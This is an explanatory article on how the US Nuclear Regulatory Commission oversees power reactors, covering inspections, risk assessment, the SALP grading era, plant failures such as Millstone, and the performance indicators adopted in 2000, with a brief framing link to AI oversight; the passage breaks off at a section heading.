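# The Reactor Oversight Process: inspecting nuclear plants by performance indicators, and what it suggests for AI oversight

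## How US power reactors are inspected

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, has used the Reactor Oversight Process to inspect and assess operating power reactors since April 2000. The process uses numbers that plant operators report every quarter and problems that NRC inspectors find on site. Published rules determine how the agency responds to this evidence. Every plant receives a fixed minimum of inspection, and plants with worse results receive more. In the NRC's assessments for 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors under the process were in the best performance category, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The process is relevant to other complex and dangerous technologies, including frontier AI, because their overseers also have to judge a company's safety from a few numbers and a limited number of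 visits.

### Licensees and inspectors

A company needs an NRC licence to run a power reactor, and as the licensee it has primary responsibility for safety. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, the licensee must follow the NRC's regulations and the terms of its licence, which include detailed technical limits for operating that particular plant. It must also give the agency the technical information the agency needs. The NRC checks compliance and can issue a notice of violation, which normally requires a written reply and a correction. It can also impose a fine, order changes, suspend or revoke the licence, or shut the plant down. From 2022 to 2024 the NRC took 30 significant enforcement actions against operating power reactors, and all of them were notices of violation without a fine.

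Resident inspectors, NRC employees who work full time at one plant, do much of the checking. The agency began using them as a trial in 1974 and now stations at least two at each site. On a typical day, according to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, walk through parts of the plant and ask workers whether anything worries them. They are also the agency's first source of information when something goes wrong. Because a person who spends years at one plant may come to see it as its staff do, the NRC limits residents to seven years at a plant, discourages them from socializing with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier ties. Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years.

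Specialists from the NRC's four regional offices cover subjects that need deeper expertise, such as fire protection, radiation protection, emergency planning and security. According to the NRC's 2020 *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, they conduct 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year. Workers and members of the public can also report concerns directly to the NRC, which receives about 300 such allegations in a typical year. About 70 percent of the issues come from current or former employees of licensees and their contractors, and the NRC has substantiated about a fifth of the allegations.

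### Inspecting by sample

Every plant receives at least the baseline inspection programme. Before the cuts of 2026, this took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's top staff official to its commissioners. That is roughly one person's working year, at a site where several hundred people work and the reactors run day and night. The figure excludes the time resident inspectors spend keeping up with the state of the plant, so the NRC's presence is larger than it suggests. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group that has often criticised the agency, estimated in its 2010 review that the NRC audits only about 5 percent of plant activities each year.

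The NRC chooses this small share by risk. It looks most often at the equipment and tasks whose failure could start an accident or make one worse. When the process began, a panel of managers and their staff set the number of items to inspect in each area. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Inspection Program* (2024) explains that they relied on expert judgement and risk information. After the first year, inspectors complained that the fixed numbers kept them from using what they knew about a particular plant, and the agency let them inspect up to 15 percent more or fewer items. The sample is therefore not random, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for it.

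Sampling is likely to detect widespread carelessness but can easily miss an isolated fault, however grave. Suppose, for simplicity, that inspectors picked one task in 20 at random. If ten tasks in a year contained a serious mistake, the chance of missing all ten would be about 60 percent. If a hundred did, the chance of missing them all would be well under 1 percent. This fits the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, which calls the baseline inspection "indicative and not diagnostic". An inspector's finding is a sign that something in the licensee's way of working may be wrong. Supplemental inspections, which the NRC adds when results worsen, establish the cause. Inspectors write up only problems, since the agency has no objective criteria for rating good work, so a clean report means that they found nothing in their sample serious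 enough to record.

The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that any mistake an NRC inspector finds has already got past all of the licensee's own checks, so both the mistake and the checks need fixing. The group also argues that if inspectors see only one task in 20, each problem they find implies another 19 that nobody has found. This estimate is shaky because it assumes that uninspected work goes wrong as often as inspected work. Inspectors deliberately look where a failure would matter most, and licensees may take more care there. Inspectors may also have chosen an area because the licensee's own reviews pointed to trouble. But the point about failed checks does not depend on this estimate, and it explains why the NRC pays so much attention to how licensees find their own mistakes.

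### The corrective action program

Every licensee runs a corrective action program, which the NRC defines as the system a utility uses to find and fix problems at its plant. A worker who notices a leaking valve or a wrong step in a procedure reports it. Staff then judge how much it matters for safety, decide how soon to deal with it, and track it until it is fixed. For more serious problems, they also look for the underlying cause and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere in the plant.

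The NRC regards a plant's corrective action program as the licensee's primary means of keeping the plant safe. It has little choice but to rely on the program, because inspectors see only a small fraction of the work at a plant. The licensee's staff are present for all of it, so most problems will come to light through them or not at all. When inspectors find a minor violation, the NRC normally closes the case once the licensee has entered it in the program, without checking that the repair was made. The NRC says that if it lost confidence in a plant's program, the ordinary oversight process would no longer be suitable for that plant.

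Inspectors therefore inspect the program as well as the plant. They check how the licensee handles problems in each area they visit, review trends twice a year, and examine selected issues in depth. Every three years, they review the whole program. They may use the licensee's self-assessments to decide what to inspect, but never to replace their own inspections.

Self-checking can fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists followed ten plants from November 1996 to January 1998 and counted more than 200 reported problems. Workers found some, NRC inspectors found others, and some became obvious when equipment broke. The plants' internal auditors, whose work federal law requires, found none. The study predates the Reactor Oversight Process, and its criticism is of the auditors, not the workers who reported problems. More recent evidence comes from the NRC's list of accident sequence precursors,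 which are events or faults that brought a plant measurably closer to severe fuel damage. For precursors from 2015 to 2024 in which an inspection finding had added significantly to the risk, the NRC identified the main causes as inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programs. The NRC therefore relies on each licensee's own system for finding and fixing problems, knowing that this system has often failed when a plant gets into trouble.

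### How a reactor accident unfolds

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it will eventually overheat and melt. Most of a plant's safety equipment exists to prevent this. Trouble starts with an initiating event, which is a disruption to the plant's steady operation, such as the loss of power from the grid or of the water supply that carries heat away. The usual response is a scram, a rapid shutdown of the reactor triggered by the operators or an automatic system. Most scrams end uneventfully, but each is a disturbance that the plant's equipment and operators have to handle correctly.

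After the shutdown, cooling may depend on standby safety pumps and emergency diesel generators, which sit idle most of the time but must start immediately when needed. Because a standby pump rarely runs, it can be broken for months without anyone knowing. The NRC gives the example of freezing weather, which can disable several supposedly independent pieces of equipment at once, with no sign of a problem until someone tries to use them. Licensees therefore test standby systems regularly, and inspectors watch the tests.

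If cooling fails anyway, three physical barriers stand between the radioactive material and the public. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*, a brochure for general readers, lists them as the sealed fuel rods, the steel reactor vessel with its piping, and the reinforced concrete containment building. The emergency plan is a further layer. Using successive layers so that no single failure can harm the public is called defence in depth. The NRC built most of its seven cornerstones, the areas of safety and security that it assesses separately, around these layers.

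### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers estimate how likely the whole chain of failures is using probabilistic risk assessment, which the federal *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 applied to American reactors. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they trace the combinations of further failures that would damage the fuel and estimate the probability of each failure. They multiply the event's frequency by the probabilities of the failures in one chain to get the frequency of that accident. Adding these frequencies for all the chains gives the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged.

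An example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose that a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years (0.05 per year), that both of its emergency diesel generators then fail one time in 1,000, and that in one such case out of five nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of core damage by this route is

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years of operation, which engineers write as 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The answer is only as good as the numbers that go into it. If a hard frost could thicken the oil in both generators at the same time, the figure of one in 1,000 would be far too hopeful. The NRC itself warns its inspectors that a numerical risk estimate means little to someone who does not understand the main assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

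The same arithmetic explains why a regulator cannot measure safety by counting serious accidents. Suppose all the chains together came to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year at each of 95 reactors. Core damage would then occur somewhere in the country about once every 530 years on average. If the risk at one plant rose tenfold, that plant would still run for an average of 5,000 years before an accident, so its record would almost certainly be as free of accidents as a good plant's.

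Precursors are more common. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage, given that the event had happened, was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance was at least one in 1,000. In the example above, the loss of grid power would leave a chance of 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000, so it would be a precursor but not a significant one. The NRC identified only 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, or about one per reactor every 13 years, which is enough to follow the industry as a whole but far too few to grade a single plant every quarter.

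### Indicators and gaming

For that purpose, the NRC needs to track events that happen more often and have some connection with accidents. An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for something that can't be measured directly. In the Reactor Oversight Process, a performance indicator is a number that the licensee reports each quarter and the NRC compares with fixed thresholds. One indicator listed in the NRC's *ROP Framework* is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, a little under a year of continuous running. King considers scrams a useful measure because the events behind them can challenge safety systems and operators, and because the count leaves little room for interpretation.

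Safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators, which record failures that have already happened, from leading indicators, which change before a failure. The same indicator can be either, depending on the failure in question. A rise in scrams comes after the poor maintenance that caused it, but before any damage to the fuel. A growing backlog of overdue repairs might warn of trouble earlier, although it is harder to say how much risk a given backlog adds. Lagging indicators tend to be easy to count and to defend in a dispute with a licensee, but they may arrive too late to be of much use. In 2006 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, criticised the NRC for being slow to improve its ability to spot early signs of declining safety.

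When an indicator has consequences, the people it measures have a reason to game it, which means improving the indicator without improving what it stands for. A plant can reduce its scrams by maintaining its pumps better, or by keeping a reactor running when a cautious operator would have shut it down. The two look the same in the quarterly figures.

The NRC is better equipped to catch false reporting than gaming in this sense. Inspectors check for invented figures by comparing samples of the reported data with operating logs and maintenance records, and wilful misreporting is among the few offences for which the NRC still generally reserves its fines. If a licensee took a risk to obtain a figure but reported it accurately, this comparison will not reveal the problem, so the NRC depends on inspectors who know the plant well enough to question the decision behind the figure.

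## SALP ratings and the watch list, 1980 to 1999

Before April 2000, the NRC relied mainly on the judgment of its inspectors and managers to decide which plants were doing badly. Groups of managers read and discussed each plant's record, then gave the plant grades. Several plants declined for years while the NRC was grading them, and the agency designed the Reactor Oversight Process largely in response to those cases.

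### How SALP worked

In the 1970s the NRC gave reactors letter grades from A to C twice a year, and a C meant acceptable performance. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, has recalled that Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had B grades not long before one of its reactors partly melted down in March 1979. The NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) in 1980 as part of its response to the accident. NRC managers wanted to send inspectors where they were most needed, and to tell licensees and the public what the agency thought of each plant.

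The NRC's *Briefing on Inspection Criteria, Evolution of Assessment, and SALP System* (1996), the transcript of a meeting at which agency managers explained the system to the commissioners, describes the steps of an assessment. During each cycle of 12 to 24 months, inspectors completed a core set of 18 inspection procedures to gather some evidence on every part of the plant's work. Weeks before the assessment, NRC staff summarised the evidence from inspection reports, enforcement cases, the licensee's own event reports and a small set of performance indicators. A resident inspector might write up operations, and a regional specialist might write up engineering.

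A board of three senior managers, two from the regional office and one from headquarters, then met for most of a day. Inspectors attended and answered questions but had no vote. The board discussed four functional areas and voted on a grade of 1, 2 or 3 for each: operations, maintenance, engineering, and plant support (which included radiation protection, security and emergency planning). Votes of two to one were fairly common. The dissenter usually agreed after discussion, and if not, the head of the regional office decided. The NRC presented the report at a public meeting near the plant, where the licensee could dispute its grades. A licensee that received a 3 also had to explain in writing how it would respond. In the next cycle, an area graded 1 normally received only the core inspection, and weaker areas received more.

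The NRC revised the system repeatedly:

| From | Functional areas | Meaning of the best, middle and worst grades | Usual cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 18 | Above average, average, below average | Up to 2 years |
| 1982 | 9 | High, satisfactory, minimally satisfactory | 12 months |
| 1984 | 10 | Unchanged | 18 months |
| 1985 | 11 | Unchanged | 18 months |
| 1988 | 7 | Substantially exceeds requirements, above requirements, meets minimal requirements | 15 months |
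| 1990 | 7 | Superior, good, acceptable | 15 months |
| 1993 | 4 | Unchanged | 18 months |

From 1982 on, even the lowest SALP grade, a 3, was a pass. In 1990 the commissioners considered adding a grade for unacceptable performance and voted against it. They reasoned that SALP looked back over many months, whereas the NRC would have to act against an unsafe plant at once. That reasoning is sound, but the decision left the public with a scale that rated a plant close to the limit "acceptable". Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC from 1995 to 1999, pointed out that under the written definition a licensee could get a 3 without having shown that it clearly understood the safety implications of significant problems. Frank Miraglia, who then ran the NRC's reactor office, compared a 3 to a C on the report card of a teenager whose parents think he could do better.

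### Senior management meetings and the watch list

In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater, the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and several other pieces of equipment failed. Miraglia later called it a "close call". The NRC's top staff official wrote in 1986 that the agency had not always promptly recognised the symptoms of a plant's decline. SALP boards met too rarely to provide an early warning, and each looked at a single plant from one region's viewpoint.

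From April 1986, the agency's most senior managers met every six months to compare plants across the country. Regional and headquarters managers first reviewed every reactor at screening meetings and picked out those that worried them. For each of these, the senior managers asked whether they understood the plant's performance and its trend, whether they had made their concerns clear to the licensee, and whether the licensee had a programme to fix the problems.

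If they could not answer, they could send a diagnostic evaluation team, a large group of specialists that examined the whole plant, including its management. The first few visits were trials at plants whose owners had volunteered. The teams were expensive, and by the end of 1996 the NRC had sent only about 14.

The senior managers put the plants that worried them most on the watch list. A listed plant received much more inspection and a lot of bad publicity, and its owner usually had to spend heavily to get it removed. Because listing was so drastic, the NRC later introduced a milder step, the trending letter, which warned a licensee that its performance was slipping. Senior managers sometimes also met with a company's directors, as they did over Turkey Point in Florida after the plant had been on the list for three or four years without enough progress. James Taylor, the NRC's top staff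 official in 1996, believed that the meeting triggered the changes that followed, and said that Turkey Point had since come close to earning the best SALP grades.

### Complaints that the ratings were subjective

Licensees complained that their grades depended too much on individual inspectors. Senior resident inspectors once sat on the SALP boards, and around 1990 companies told the NRC that they felt captive to these inspectors. The agency responded by restricting the vote to senior managers, which made the grades more consistent but took the vote away from the senior resident inspector, who knew the plant best.

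The complaints continued in a survey of nuclear plant executives and managers that the consultancy Towers Perrin published in 1994. Zack Pate, a former head of the industry's safety institute, showed some of the results to the commissioners at the NRC's *Public Meeting on Stakeholders' Concerns* (1998). Fifty-nine percent of site executives and 63 percent of plant managers said the agency frequently went beyond its regulations. Respondents also tended to agree that inspectors used their reports to press for changes of little or no safety value, and that regional staff tried to influence plants according to a subjective view of good management.

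Pate noted that the same people overwhelmingly rated the technical limits in their licences as very important to safety, and he took this as a sign that they had answered fairly. It does suggest that they were not hostile to regulation in general. But they had an interest in lighter supervision, and a survey of their opinions cannot show whether any plant received the wrong grade.

Some of the industry's critics had a similar objection. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, argued that SALP covered such broad areas over such long periods that NRC managers could always find a few examples to support what they already thought of a plant. The licensee could then reply that the examples were nearly two years old and the problem had gone away. Nils Diaz, an NRC commissioner, read about ten SALP reports and complained that they contained accusations of "weakness" or "lack of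 sensitivity" but no explanation of what was actually wrong.

Arthur Andersen, a firm the NRC hired to review the senior management meetings, reported in December 1996 that the process was highly subjective and lacked rigour. The criteria for listing a plant were unclear, and some managers were confused about their role in the meetings. The firm also found ten plants that were not on the watch list even though their performance indicators resembled those of listed plants. This is better evidence than the survey because it compares the NRC's decisions with data the agency already had. The managers may have known something reassuring about the ten plants that the indicators did not cover, but without clear criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the decisions were right.

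### Plants listed late or not at all

The most damaging charge was that the NRC knew about bad plants and left them alone. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) reported that 41 plants, or 37 percent of the national total, had been on the watch list at some time in the previous 11 years. The list had 14 plants in 1997, the most since 1988. The NRC had long known that about half of the listed plants were poor performers before it listed them.

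GAO examined three sites in detail, and Salem in New Jersey shows the pattern well. The NRC's senior managers first discussed the plant in January 1990. In 1994 one reactor shut down after marsh grass clogged the water intake, and the NRC sent its fourth special team in four years. In January 1995 workers found that a valve would not open automatically. The licence required the owner to fix it within three days or shut the reactor down, but the reactor ran for another four months. The owner shut both reactors in May and June 1995. The NRC did not put Salem on the watch list until January 1997, and admitted that it should have done so much sooner. Before allowing a restart, it required the owner to resolve 43 technical problems. The NRC had known about 38 of them while the plant was running.

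The NRC never put the Cooper plant in Nebraska on the watch list, though it discussed the plant at every senior management meeting from June 1993 to January 1997 and sent it three trending letters. The owner shut the plant down in 1994 because of failures in its safety systems, some of them very long-standing.

Other plants stayed on the list for years. The two reactors at Dresden in Illinois had been on it for seven years when GAO reported, and Lochbaum counts nearly eight years on the list during SALP's final ten. A long stay might only mean that the NRC demanded lasting improvement before it removed a plant. But listing a plant did not commit the agency to do anything more if the plant failed to improve. When Jackson asked her managers how they decided that "enough is enough", Miraglia answered that they needed a clear safety concern with a basis in the regulations, and that they had to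 make a new case each time. The only operating plant the NRC had ever ordered to shut down was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after the agency found control room staff asleep.

GAO gave several reasons for this patience. The NRC had no precise definition of a safe plant and presumed that a plant running as designed was safe. Officials believed that a plant could tolerate many faults because it had several layers of protection. They also put great trust in licensees' promises. The NRC replied that the problems had not been serious enough to justify shutting down the plants, although it accepted that safety margins had fallen.

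### Millstone and Maine Yankee

Millstone, a three-reactor site in Connecticut, did the most to discredit the system. According to an independent audit in 1996, its managers had decided in the late 1980s to cut costs to prepare for a more competitive electricity market. They put off maintenance and let the list of unfinished repairs grow. NRC managers noticed the decline and first discussed the site in June 1991. Each time they considered stronger action, the company had a new improvement plan or new managers, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that this had "lulled" the agency into waiting.

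In May 1993 a valve at one of the reactors began to leak. Workers tried about 30 times over 74 days to stop the leak without shutting down the reactor, but they damaged the valve so badly that they had to shut down anyway. The NRC's senior resident inspector had recommended ordering a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no legal basis for it. The NRC later fined the company $237,500, less than the agency's own estimate of what one day of shutdown cost a licensee (at least $249,000).

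The NRC put Millstone on the watch list in January 1996, and two months later the site was on the cover of *Time*. That year the agency discovered that the plant had been operating for many years outside its design basis, the set of functions and limits the NRC had approved for its equipment. This was worse than a backlog of repairs because the NRC's confidence in every plant rested on the assumption that it was running as designed. The agency had to ask all 110 licensed plants to certify that they were running as designed.

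At the NRC briefing in December 1996, Jackson asked why all the assessments had not caught Millstone. Her managers said they had recognised many of the problems but, in Taylor's words, "weren't stitching them together". They said the design faults had been missed because the inspection programme had come to concentrate on daily operations, and resident inspectors had no training in plant design. No grading system could have caught those faults, because nobody was collecting the evidence.

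Maine Yankee added to the doubts in the same year. The NRC sent a special team to do an independent safety assessment of the plant. The team's results made the commissioners want to understand how the agency judged plants, so they called the December briefing. Jackson said that the plant's managers had failed to find and correct problems in areas they considered, sometimes wrongly, unimportant for safety.

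### The case for judgment

Kenneth Rogers, another commissioner, defended the use of judgment at the same briefing. He argued that the NRC's real concern was how much safety margin a plant had left and how fast it was losing it, and he doubted that any set of numbers would ever measure this unambiguously. Two plants could both be rated 3, he said, although one was improving and the other was getting worse, and someone who knew both plants could tell which was which.

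The NRC's early performance indicators give him some support. The agency developed eight of them after 1986, and licensees supplied most of the data. An internal study found two reactors with similar figures, although the NRC had one on its list of good performers and the other on its watch list. The official who did the study explained that the managers of the better plant reported problems more readily. Without an inspector's knowledge of the managers' habits, someone reading the figures would have ranked the plants together.

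However, the same study found that the indicators of many watch-list plants had worsened markedly one or two years before the NRC listed them. Millstone's began to worsen in 1992, more than three years before it was listed. The study compared listed plants with good ones, so it does not show how many false alarms the indicators would have raised.

Millstone can therefore support either side. The senior resident inspector judged the situation correctly in 1993, but his superiors did not act on his assessment. Officials could always find a reason to give the licensee more time. A rule that required a specific response to a given level of evidence would have removed some of that discretion.

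Licensees wanted the NRC to rely less on expert judgment, but GAO wanted it to rely more. GAO asked for firm deadlines and sanctions, but it also wanted inspectors to assess whether a plant's managers were competent, because bad management was behind the problems at all three sites it had studied. The NRC had dropped such assessments in the early 1990s, and its officials said they lacked the skills to make them.

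### The pressure for change in 1998

Several states were opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and nuclear plants might have to sell power at market prices. GAO cited a forecast that as many as 37 nuclear sites might close because their costs were too high. Regulators feared that owners would save money at the expense of safety, as Millstone's had done, while owners worried that they could not afford unpredictable regulatory demands. Earle Nye, who ran Texas Utilities and chaired the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, told the commissioners in July 1998 that the industry had never been safer and needed more flexibility.

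Pate was blunter, saying that NRC staff had become more defensive since Millstone and were making more unreasonable demands. He cited a company that had needed 100 pages of documents to change its site managers' job title to vice president.

Senator Pete Domenici, an ally of the industry, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, and in 1998 he threatened deep cuts unless the agency changed its ways. In *Near Death*, the agency's historian, Wellock, links the creation of the Reactor Oversight Process to this episode, to deregulation, and to the failures at Millstone and Maine Yankee. Congress was also hearing the opposite complaint. On 30 July 1998, GAO testified that more effective action was needed against problem plants, and the testimony was published as *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998).

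The NRC's staff had already drafted a replacement for SALP that spring, which would have rated plants green, yellow or red. Lochbaum mocked it as the old three grades renamed as colours, and the commissioners shelved it. Jackson invited the industry and its critics to a public meeting on 17 July. On 28 July, the Nuclear Energy Institute presented its own proposal for a new oversight process to NRC staff, and in August Jackson sent the staff a memo setting out the reforms she wanted.

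The system's first outline came from the companies it was meant to control, which is a reasonable cause for wariness, but the NRC also opened the design to others. Hundreds of people, including inspectors, state officials and public interest groups, attended a four-day workshop that autumn, and the staff changed their draft as a result. Lochbaum took part in the reform and later judged the outcome far superior to SALP.

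The staff sent their plan to the commissioners on 8 January 1999 in a paper, SECY-99-007. It set out the seven cornerstones and the fixed responses of the present process. The agency had already suspended SALP.

### The 1999 pilot

The NRC tried out the new process at eight sites, two in each of its four regions, from 30 May to 27 November 1999. The sites included Salem and Cooper. *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (Travers, 2000), the top staff official's report to the commissioners, concluded that the process was more objective and predictable than the old one and ready for use at every plant.

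Most of the process worked. Every plant submitted its indicators on time, although some made substantial errors that lasted for months, partly because the definitions were ambiguous. Several indicators crossed the first threshold, and inspectors made three findings serious enough to rate above the lowest level. The NRC missed its 120-day deadline for settling two of them. An independent review identified no serious findings that the staff had wrongly placed in the lowest category. But when staff compared the worksheets for rating findings with the plants' own risk studies, they found that the worksheets sometimes underestimated the risk because the worksheets left out certain routes to an accident.

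The pilot could not show whether the process would detect a plant in serious decline. No plant did badly enough to trigger a response above the second planned level, so the staff tested the higher levels on paper, using events at plants outside the pilot. This is unsurprising for such a short trial. Over the 11 years that GAO studied, fewer than four of about 110 reactors joined the watch list a year. At that rate, the chance that any of the 13 reactors at the pilot sites would have joined it within six months was about one in five.

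Some of the NRC's regional staff doubted that the new process would reveal a decline before a plant had lost much of its safety margin. Travers expected their doubts to fade, and attributed them partly to inexperience with using the process on problem plants. Lochbaum told the Senate in *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists* that the new process looked sound on paper, but that the old one had too. He said the results would depend on how the NRC carried out the new process.

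### The commissioners' votes

All five commissioners approved SECY-99-007 in early 1999, and their comments appear in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Greta Dicus objected that some thresholds were so lax that they were meaningless. A plant's scram rate would be unacceptable only above 25 per 7,000 hours of operation, which the staff themselves considered impossible to reach in practice. Several other indicators had no unacceptable level. Jeffrey Merrifield worried that an annual review of the worst plants would turn into another watch list. Jackson accepted that managers would sometimes need to depart from the fixed responses but warned that too much flexibility would make the system unpredictable again.

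In March and April 2000 the commissioners voted unanimously to end SALP and start the new process at every operating plant except D.C. Cook in Michigan, which had long been shut down. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows how much they still disagreed about the role of judgment. The staff wanted inspectors to be able to write about general weaknesses, such as poor problem solving, even when no indicator or finding had crossed a threshold. Richard Meserve, the new chairman, agreed because he did not want to stop inspectors from reporting bad trends that the process might miss. Diaz feared that this would let subjectivity "creep back". Merrifield wanted to keep the inspectors' observations but warned against using them as a "bully pulpit". Edward McGaffigan would not support taking such weaknesses into account until the commissioners had approved a method.

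Diaz wanted the top staff official to approve each exception to the fixed responses beforehand and to report all exceptions to the commissioners every year. McGaffigan, who cited Lochbaum on this point, wanted exceptions to be rare and the reasons for them public.

Less than three weeks before the new process started, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC not to count scrams that operators triggered by hand, arguing that counting them might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor. The commissioners kept manual scrams in the indicator. Merrifield had raised the subject with many plant managers over the previous year, and none had mentioned this danger. Meserve still asked the staff to review the indicator quickly. He also asked them to look for indicators that would give earlier warning, and told NRC management to keep listening to the inspectors who doubted that the process would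 catch a declining plant in time.

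## The seven cornerstones and the performance indicators, 2000

The Reactor Oversight Process started on 2 April 2000, with seven cornerstones replacing SALP's four functional areas. Licensees reported at least one performance indicator for each cornerstone. The designers chose the cornerstones before looking for indicators, so the indicators had gaps where something mattered for safety but nobody could count it reliably.

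### From public safety to seven cornerstones

After the workshop of autumn 1998, NRC staff split into three groups, one for the framework and indicators, one for inspection, and one for combining the results. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2022) describes how they started from the agency's mission of protecting the public and used the goals in its strategic plan to identify which parts of a licensee's performance affected that mission. The goals were to have few events that could lead to a reactor accident, no significant radiation exposures, no increase in releases above the legal limits, and no serious breakdown of security. The staff turned these goals into three performance areas: reactor safety, radiation safety, and safeguards, which means protection against sabotage and the theft of nuclear material.

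Reactor safety has four cornerstones, which follow the course of an accident:

- **Initiating events:** the licensee should keep these disruptions rare.
- **Mitigating systems:** the pumps, generators and other equipment that respond to a disruption should be ready and should work.
- **Barrier integrity:** the three physical barriers around the radioactive material should hold.
- **Emergency preparedness:** the plant's staff should be able to carry out the emergency plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency oversees the measures outside the plant.

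Radiation safety has two cornerstones, one for the public and one for workers, because a plant in no danger of an accident can still expose people to radiation during routine operation. Security is the seventh cornerstone.

The staff also identified three weaknesses that could affect every cornerstone: human error, poor problem solving, and a workplace where people are afraid to raise concerns. They relied on inspections of the corrective action program to detect poor problem solving. For the other two, they assumed that if the plant's results were acceptable, the work of the plant's workers was too, and that an unhealthy workplace would cause enough trouble to show up in the indicators or the inspections. They therefore concluded that the NRC did not need to assess safety culture separately.

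### What an indicator could measure

For each cornerstone, the staff listed the important attributes, such as design, procedures and the condition of equipment, and asked which ones an indicator could measure. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives their requirements. An indicator had to be objective and verifiable, cover a reasonable sample of the work, and allow a threshold related to risk. It also had to encourage sensible behaviour and leave enough time to correct a problem before it endangered the public. The staff used baseline inspection for any attribute, or part of an attribute, that no qualifying indicator covered.

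The staff rejected several proposed indicators. The industry had suggested one for leakage from the containment building, but some licensees recorded the leakage they found while others recorded only what remained after repairs, and meaningful data came only from shutdowns. Containment, one of the three barriers, therefore has no indicator, and inspectors review leak tests of its valves instead. The staff also rejected a count of emergency training sessions, because completing a course does not prove that someone can do the job, and a count of safety system startups, because it identified no weak plant that the other indicators had missed.

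The lack of indicators for design was a larger gap. The staff tested their draft indicators on 17 reactors that senior managers had already judged, including the three at Millstone. The indicators generally separated the best plants from the worst, but some of the poorly rated plants had faults, including design faults, for which no valid indicator existed. A badly designed safety system can start on time in every routine test and still fail in the accident it was built to handle, and only someone who examines the design is likely to notice the problem.

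### The current indicators

Reporting is formally voluntary. NEI 99-02, a guideline that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) produces jointly with the NRC, defines the indicators. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, licensees have used the guideline's eighth revision since 1 January 2025. When a licensee and the NRC disagree about what counts, they settle it at public meetings, and the approved answer becomes part of the guidance. NEI (2024) counted more than 50 such answers since the previous revision in 2013.

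The table lists the public indicators and their thresholds from the NRC's technical basis. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. US plants use either pressurised-water or boiling-water reactors, and one indicator has a different threshold for each. A figure that crosses no threshold is Green, and a dash means the NRC has set no threshold.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | Calculation | White | Yellow | Red |
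|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams | Scrams while critical × 7,000 ÷ critical hours, over 4 quarters | Above 3.0 | Above 6.0 | Above 25.0 |
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes | Changes of over 20% of full power, begun within 72 hours of finding a problem and excluding scrams, × 7,000 ÷ critical hours, over 4 quarters | Above 6 | – | – |
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams with complications | Number of scrams in 4 quarters with any of six listed complications | Above 1 | – | – |
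| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures | Number of events in 4 quarters that prevented, or could have prevented, a safety function | Above 5 (pressurised-water) or 6 (boiling-water) | – | – |
| Mitigating systems | Mitigating Systems Performance Index, calculated separately for five systems | Change in core damage frequency per year, from 12 quarters of data | Above 1 × 10⁻⁶, or too many component failures | Above 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Above 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
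| Barrier integrity | Reactor coolant activity | Highest monthly radioactivity ÷ licence limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | – |
| Barrier integrity | Reactor coolant leakage | Highest monthly identified leakage ÷ licence limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | – |
| Emergency preparedness | Drill and exercise performance | Correct and timely emergency decisions and notifications ÷ opportunities, over 8 quarters | Below 90% | Below 70% | – |
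| Emergency preparedness | Drill participation | Key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in 8 quarters ÷ all key emergency staff | Below 80% | Below 60% | – |
| Emergency preparedness | Emergency facility and equipment readiness | Number of losses of a key emergency function in the quarter that lasted over 168 hours with no substitute | 1 or more | 3 or more | – |
| Occupational radiation safety | Exposure control | Failures to control high-radiation areas + unintended exposures, over 4 quarters | Above 2 | Above 5 | – |
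| Public radiation safety | Radioactive effluent | Number of releases in 4 quarters above set dose values | Above 1 | Above 3 | – |
| Security | Availability of security equipment | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The NRC withholds the security results because they could help an attacker.

The readiness indicator is the newest. In January 2025 it replaced one for emergency sirens, which many sites were giving up in favour of a national alert system. Under the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Frequently Asked Question 22-01* (2022), a licensee counts a loss only if staff cannot perform the function at all for more than 168 hours (one week) without a break, measured from when the licensee discovers the problem. The licensee should still record any loss of 12 hours or more. The indicator therefore measures how quickly a licensee restores or replaces what it has lost, but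 gives little information about how often things break.

### Scrams per 7,000 critical hours

The scram indicator shows how a licensee's count becomes a colour:

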